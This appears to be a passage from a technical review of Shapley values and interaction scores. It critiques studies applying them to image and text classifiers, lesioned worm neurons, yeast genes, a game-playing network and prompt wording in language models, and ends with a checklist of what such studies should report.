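Chang and colleagues prove that the second differences are all positive or zero exactly when the game is convex, meaning that a player's contribution never falls as a coalition grows. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley values of a convex game are stable, so no group receives less than it could produce by itself, which is not guaranteed in other games.

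Their main example has eight players, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,4x_4)+\max(6x_5,6x_6,6x_7,7x_8).$$

Player 8 has the largest weight, 7, but its Shapley value is only 10/4, which is less than the 13/4 of player 4, whose weight is 4. Player 8 adds 7 if it arrives before players 5, 6 and 7. Otherwise it adds only 1, because one of them has already produced 6. Player 4 adds either 4 or 3 in every order, so its average is higher.

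Chang and colleagues consider this ranking counterintuitive. Their rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same formula but replaces every negative second difference in the gains with zero. Player 8 then receives 7 and player 4 receives 4. In a convex game, API gives the ordinary Shapley values.

API was tested on image classifiers and a classifier of film reviews. In one test, images were divided into 400 patches, which were restored from highest score to lowest until the prediction almost exactly matched the original. This took 203 patches on average with API, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP and 282 for Shapley values computed with the same approximation as API. The last comparison is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in how they treat negative interactions. In another test, which measured the output after adding or removing patches, KernelSHAP sometimes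 did better than API.

For a negative review, the approximate Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". API's explanation is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the whole phrase. The patch test is better evidence, though it measures how well API ranks patches, not whether the sizes of its scores are correct.

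The main objection to API is that it gives up efficiency. In the eight-player example, its shares add up to 32, but the output is 11. Chang and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that a fixed total forces some players' shares down. But without a fixed total, the shares are no longer parts of the prediction, and duplicating a feature can increase their sum without changing the output.

API is also not linear, so averaging its scores over several reference inputs can give a different result from applying the rule to the average game. It also treats increases and decreases in the output differently. Two redundant features that each raise the output by 10 score 10 each, but two that each lower it by 10 score −5 each, because their interaction is positive. Chang and colleagues warn against discarding negative interactions where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

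The original ranking is also reasonable for some purposes. Player 8 has the larger effect alone, but player 4 is harder to replace, since removing it from the full set lowers the value by 3, while removing player 8 lowers it by 1. The stability argument doesn't determine which player matters more, because features cannot leave a model to form a coalition of their own. An analyst can report both facts by keeping the two parts of the Shapley value separate, as 7 − 4.5 for player 8 and 4 − 0.75 for player 4. This shows the redundancy without changing the total.

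### Claims about the model, the data and the world

Suppose a hospital's model predicts recovery from patients' records, and the entries for two drugs have a negative interaction score. Someone could use this score to make a claim about the model, the patients in the data or the drugs.

The score most directly supports the claim about the model when it comes from a single reference input or the interventional game, because calculating it then involves an experiment on the model, which is run on altered records. If one second difference is clearly non-zero, the model doesn't simply add the effects of the two entries for that patient, baseline and output scale. A score of zero is weaker evidence for additivity, which requires every second difference to be zero. Even a complete set of coalition values describes only how the output responds, and very different internal calculations can produce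 the same response.

A claim about the data might be that one drug's record adds little information once the other is known. An observational score is relevant to this claim, but correlation between the features, such as when doctors usually prescribe the two drugs together, can make the score show an interaction even when the model is additive. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes a feature's contribution to a prediction from its redundancy given all the others, and notes that a redundant feature can have a positive Shapley value. The hospital could test for redundancy by comparing how accurately it predicts recovery with and without one of the records.

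The score is a reason to investigate whether one drug weakens the other, but it does not support that claim on its own. Doctors may give both drugs mainly to the sickest patients, who recover less often for other reasons. A model trained on these records could learn a negative interaction even if the drugs do not affect each other. A randomised trial could assign patients to neither drug, the first, the second or both. If the recovery rates were 40, 60, 60 and 70 per cent respectively, the second difference would be −10 percentage points, and random assignment would justify interpreting it causally for patients like those in the trial.

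The trial would still not reveal the biological mechanism. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) similarly notes that models with a different mechanism and only simpler interactions can often reproduce the behaviour that researchers take as evidence of interactions among three or more components. The paper also notes that merging variables or combining measurements over time can create or remove interactions. Two trials of the same drugs could therefore disagree if one measured recovery after a week and the other after a year.

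## Interaction measurements in neural circuits and language models

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food by following chemical gradients (chemotaxis). In 1991, Bargmann and Horvitz published experiments in which they destroyed selected sensory neurons with a laser and tested which chemicals the worms could still find. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed these experiments as a coalition game. The players are eight of the 16 pairs of neurons in the worm's chemosensory system, and a pair is absent when the laser has destroyed both its neurons. The output is the number of times worms reached the peak of a gradient minus the number of times they reached a control spot on the other side of the plate. There is a separate game for each of the four attractants, which were serotonin, chlorine, biotin and the signalling molecule cAMP.

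A pair of neurons called ASE had the largest Shapley value in all four games. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms did better without it. Kaufman and colleagues measured interaction with the merged-player form of the Shapley interaction index. For ASE and ASH, the index was negative for every attractant except chlorine.

Kaufman and colleagues describe this as mutual suppression, because each pair of neurons contributes less when the other is intact. The index is symmetric, so suppression in both directions is a single finding. They also predict that ASE counteracts the avoidance of toxic chemicals, a behaviour in which ASH takes part, but this does not clearly follow. If ASH lowers the chemotaxis score by making worms turn away, a negative index means that ASH lowers the score more when ASE is intact, whereas an antagonist would reduce ASH's effect. A simpler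 explanation is that worms without ASE barely approach the attractant, which leaves ASH little to disrupt. The conditional values could help decide between these explanations, but the article gives only the sign of the interaction.

### Scores that rest on predictions

Eight players can form 256 coalitions, and the laser experiments covered only 31 of them. Kaufman and colleagues predicted the full set with projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves fitted to weighted sums of the inputs. When they tested the predictor by leaving out one measured configuration at a time, it explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, depending on the attractant.

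For any pair of players, the 256 coalitions divide into 64 groups of four, and each group gives one second difference. With 31 measurements, at most seven groups can be fully measured, so at least 57 of the 64 second differences for ASE and ASH depend on predicted results.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that Shapley values are more accurate than the predictions used to compute them, because errors tend to cancel in the average if the predictor is unbiased. Averaging also reduces the error in pair scores, but by less. If the error in each coalition's worth were independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in a game of eight players would be about $0.28\sigma$ for a Shapley value and about $0.45\sigma$ for a Shapley interaction index.

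A predictor can easily miss interactions in every configuration, and errors that recur across configurations don't cancel. In the running example with three features, the best additive model explains 90 per cent of the variance across the eight coalitions, but it gives every pair a score of 0 instead of 25, 5 and 15. A predictor could therefore explain 65 to 80 per cent of the variance without containing any correct information about interactions. A better test would leave out a complete group of four measurements and compare the predicted second difference with the measured one.

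The negative index for ASE and ASH is therefore a reasonable hypothesis but not an established result. The index is negative in three games, but this is only mildly reassuring because all three scores came from the same configurations and the same kind of predictor. Later experiments confirmed that ASH takes part in avoidance, which supports its negative Shapley value but not its interaction with ASE.

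A few more measurements could have made the score much more reliable. Eight configurations supply two-sevenths of the index's weight: those in which all or none of the other six pairs of neurons are intact. If the errors were independent, these eight would also account for about four-fifths of the error variance. An experimenter interested in a single interaction should measure them first.

The same article includes a study of yeast that is easier to check. The players are five genes involved in DNA repair, an absent gene is one the experimenters have deleted, and the output is survival after ultraviolet light relative to normal yeast. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements for 21 of the 32 coalitions, and their predictor explained 79.6 per cent of the variance. They then kept only the largest dividends and published them:

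| Group of genes | Dividend |
|---|---|
| *RAD18*, *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18*, *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24*, *ELG1* | 0.10 |

This table is enough to calculate any conditional value. Every group contains *RAD18*, so the other genes contribute nothing without it. With *RAD18* present, *REV3* has a value of 0.26 + 0.20/2 + 0.15/2 = 0.435, which is also the pair's index. *REV3* encodes an enzyme that copies DNA. *RAD24* and *ELG1* still contribute without *REV3*, so Kaufman and colleagues inferred that at least one other such enzyme takes part in the repair. The simplified table omits the fifth gene, *CTF18*, which contributes about 4 per cent through many small dividends.

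### Lesions in a small artificial network

Experimenters can damage and restore an artificial network as often as necessary, so they do not need predictions. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

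Fakhar and Hilgetag treated the neurons as players in one analysis and the connections in another. An absent connection transmits zero, and an absent neuron loses all its connections. The output is the average score over 16 games. Each analysis used 1,000 random orders of arrival. Together, the two analyses covered about 70,000 combinations of lesions, which took more than a million games.

Removing one element at a time gave confusing results. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, but removing neuron 0 entirely, along with that connection, did little harm. The Shapley values were more consistent. Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. The connection to neuron 0 from an input neuron labelled −4 had a large negative value.

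Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured pair interactions, using the same merged-player formula as Kaufman and colleagues. They measured only the 1,275 pairs of connections and used 100 orders of arrival instead of 1,000. The strongest positive interaction was between the self-connection of neuron 0 and the input from neuron −4.

Recordings of the neurons' activity revealed the reason. Neuron 0 stands for the command "no action". The input from −4 excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. With the rest of the network intact, the four combinations have roughly these effects:

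| Input from −4 | Self-connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Cut | Intact | Normal play |
| Intact | Cut | The player freezes and the score collapses |
| Cut | Cut | Normal play |

If $A$ is the normal score and $B$ the score of the frozen player, the second difference is $A-B-A+A=A-B$, which is positive. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this "net-synergy" and write that the two connections jointly contribute much more than the sum of their individual contributions. The arithmetic is right, but the description is misleading because cutting both connections barely changes the score. The self-connection is useful only because it cancels the damage done by the input. The input's conditional value is $B-A$, a loss, without the self-connection and zero with it. A positive index can therefore mean either that two players work only together or that one protects the system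 from the other.

A paradoxical lesion effect, or Sprague effect, occurs when a second lesion reverses the damage from the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag define it by two conditions, $\phi_i(-j)<0$ and $\phi_i(+j)>0$, so $i$ does harm only when $j$ is missing. In words, they describe the opposite, with $i$ doing harm when $j$ is intact, but only the formula fits their example.

They searched for this effect only among pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. If all 1,275 scores were normally distributed noise, about 58 would still pass. The recordings explain the interaction between the self-connection and the input from −4, so that result doesn't depend on the threshold, but the many other paradoxical effects in their diagram lack this support.

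Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret each Shapley value as a fraction of the 337 points. This is slightly inaccurate unless a network with every player removed scores zero, because the values sum to 337 minus that network's score.

### Pairs of words

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of pairwise interaction in language models. The players are tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes, in Wikipedia passages of up to 20 tokens. The study tested GPT-2, which predicts the next token from earlier ones (an autoregressive model), and BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides (a masked model).

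The model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each token it could predict. Singhvi and colleagues calculate an interaction for every entry in the list and report the length of the resulting vector relative to the length of the output vector. This score is never negative, so it can't show whether two words reinforce or duplicate each other. Sampling errors also increase it on average instead of cancelling out. The conversion to probabilities can itself create interactions.

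The formula itself is unclear. Singhvi and colleagues name the Shapley–Taylor index, but print

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(\emptyset)-\phi(A)-\phi(B)+\phi(A,B)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(\emptyset)\rVert}.$$

Under the paper's definition of $\phi$, the value of the empty set is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The surrounding text suggests that $\phi(\emptyset)$ is the output for the complete passage and $\phi(A)$ is the output without $A$. The score would then be based on a second difference, but the weight given to each coalition size would still be unclear.

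Tokens interacted less when they were further apart or further from the predicted token, so Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs at equal distances when they tested for the influence of grammar. In GPT-2, tokens with fewer grammatical links between them had higher interaction scores, with rank correlations of −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, the statistically significant correlations ranged from −0.09 to +0.04. Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 result a strong correlation in their introduction, but even a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks.

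The results for idioms are more convincing. Words in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs in both models. Interaction scores were higher for expressions whose meaning doesn't follow from their words, such as "close call", than for expressions whose words keep their usual meaning, such as "near miss". Both kinds consist of words that often occur together, so co-occurrence alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

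Singhvi and colleagues also tested a speech-recognition model on about 20 minutes of recordings, replacing omitted sounds with silence. Neighbouring slices of sound interacted more at the boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. This fits the phonetic finding that surrounding consonants affect how a vowel sounds.

An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite result for grammar. The correlation was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, and the researchers concluded that masked models rely more on syntax. That version used passages of 50 tokens and replaced absent tokens with padding. The 2025 version doesn't state what replaces an absent token or how many orders of arrival were sampled, and it doesn't explain the reversal. The passage length, the baseline or a correction to the code could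 have caused it, so the relationship between interaction and grammar remains unsettled.

The 2024 version also gives a good example of an interaction created by the baseline. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a skunk. When Singhvi and colleagues replaced either of two pixels with the baseline colour, the label changed to "mouse", but when they replaced both, it changed back to "skunk". They suspect that a single black pixel on the fur looked like an eye. If the output is 1 for "skunk" and 0 otherwise, the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The pattern resembles a paradoxical lesion effect, but the substituted colour causes it, not anything in the original photograph.

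Interaction methods are hard to check on natural text because the correct interaction scores are unknown. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) therefore trained models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars and checked which methods recovered the rules. Some methods succeeded, but only under specific configurations. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to be reliable on ordinary sentences.

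### Parts of a prompt

Other studies of language models calculate values only for single players. Fekete and Bjerva (2025), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, treat attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, as players. Behnam Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since revised with newer models, treats the words of a prompt as players. In the prompt, a simulated customer must choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350 by answering "A" or "B".

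The output is the log-odds of "A", and a placeholder replaces each absent word. Mohammadi reads the probabilities directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise. In the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, the prices and travel times together accounted for only 11.2 per cent of the total absolute Shapley values. The most influential part of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B".

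Mohammadi reports three figures for each piece of the prompt: its Shapley value, the effect of removing it from the full prompt, and the effect of adding it alone to the prompt of placeholders. Each figure describes a single piece, but subtracting the Shapley value from the removal effect also gives the piece's total removal losses.

Removing one price or travel time changed the answer by several times its Shapley value. If this change and the Shapley value have the same sign, the removal losses must add up to more than the Shapley value. The effect of the prices therefore depends heavily on the words around them, which makes sense because a number means little without a question. Finding out which words matter most would require the individual pair scores.

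Mohammadi also tested whether writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200" made the cheaper flight more attractive. Adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531, or from −0.25 to about 0.125 in log-odds. When "is priced at" replaced "costs", adding "only" had no measurable effect. The second difference, the effect of "only" with "is priced at" minus its effect with "costs", is therefore about −0.375.

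Ten such changes of wording, all of which leave the question the same, can be combined in 1,024 ways. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 of these versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A researcher who tested a single version could have reported any of the three results. Testing every version with and without "only" took 2,048 prompts, which cover every coalition of eleven players. These outputs are enough to calculate the exact interaction between "only" and each of the ten changes.

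The unchanged cases may be partly due to rounding. Both log-odds in the original comparison are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the model's calculations were too coarse to show smaller effects.

A description of the customer can have a large effect despite a small Shapley value. In the model Gemma 4 12B, a sentence identifying the respondent only as a consumer reduced the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half. This sentence received about 1 per cent of the credit in Mohammadi's tests. An analyst could measure its interaction with the price by computing the pair's removal loss.

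Many commercial models return only a sampled answer, which can differ between runs. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied this problem by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to name the disease behind a list of symptoms. The symptoms are the players, and absent symptoms are left out of the list. The output is the similarity between the model's answer to the shortened list and its answer to the full list, so it measures how much the answer changes but not which disease it changes to.

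The calculation uses the worth of each coalition several times. Naudot and colleagues show that if the software requests a new answer each time, the Shapley values may no longer add up to the total. Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it fixes this, but the stored answer is still a random draw. For pair scores, reuse also makes the scores symmetric and their totals exact, even when every apparent interaction is noise, so checking the totals can't reveal the noise. Averaging several answers for each coalition and reusing the average reduces the noise and keeps the totals exact.

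### What a study should report

A reader needs the following information to check an interaction score:

- What replaces an absent player. Singhvi and colleagues state this for speech in the 2025 version but not for text.
- The output and its scale, such as the probabilities in the word-pair study.
- The exact formula for the difference, with the weight of each coalition size. The printed formula in the word-pair study doesn't supply this.
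- The sign of the score and the four conditional values. Without them, a reader of the worm study can't tell why ASE and ASH interact negatively.
- The output with every player absent. Fakhar and Hilgetag need it to express Shapley values as shares of the game score.
- How many second differences come entirely from measurements, and how well the predictor reproduces them. For ASE and ASH, at most seven of 64 could be fully measured.
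- The number of coalitions or orders sampled for each pair, the uncertainty of each score and the number of pairs tested. A cut-off of two standard deviations selects some pairs even from pure noise.
- How many answers the analyst sampled for each coalition, and whether the calculation reused them. Reuse alone can make noisy scores look consistent.
- Results for other baselines and equivalent wordings. The effect of "only" changed direction across versions of the same question.
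- Any reversal of an earlier result, with the change in method that caused it. The two versions of the word-pair study disagree about which model relies more on grammar.
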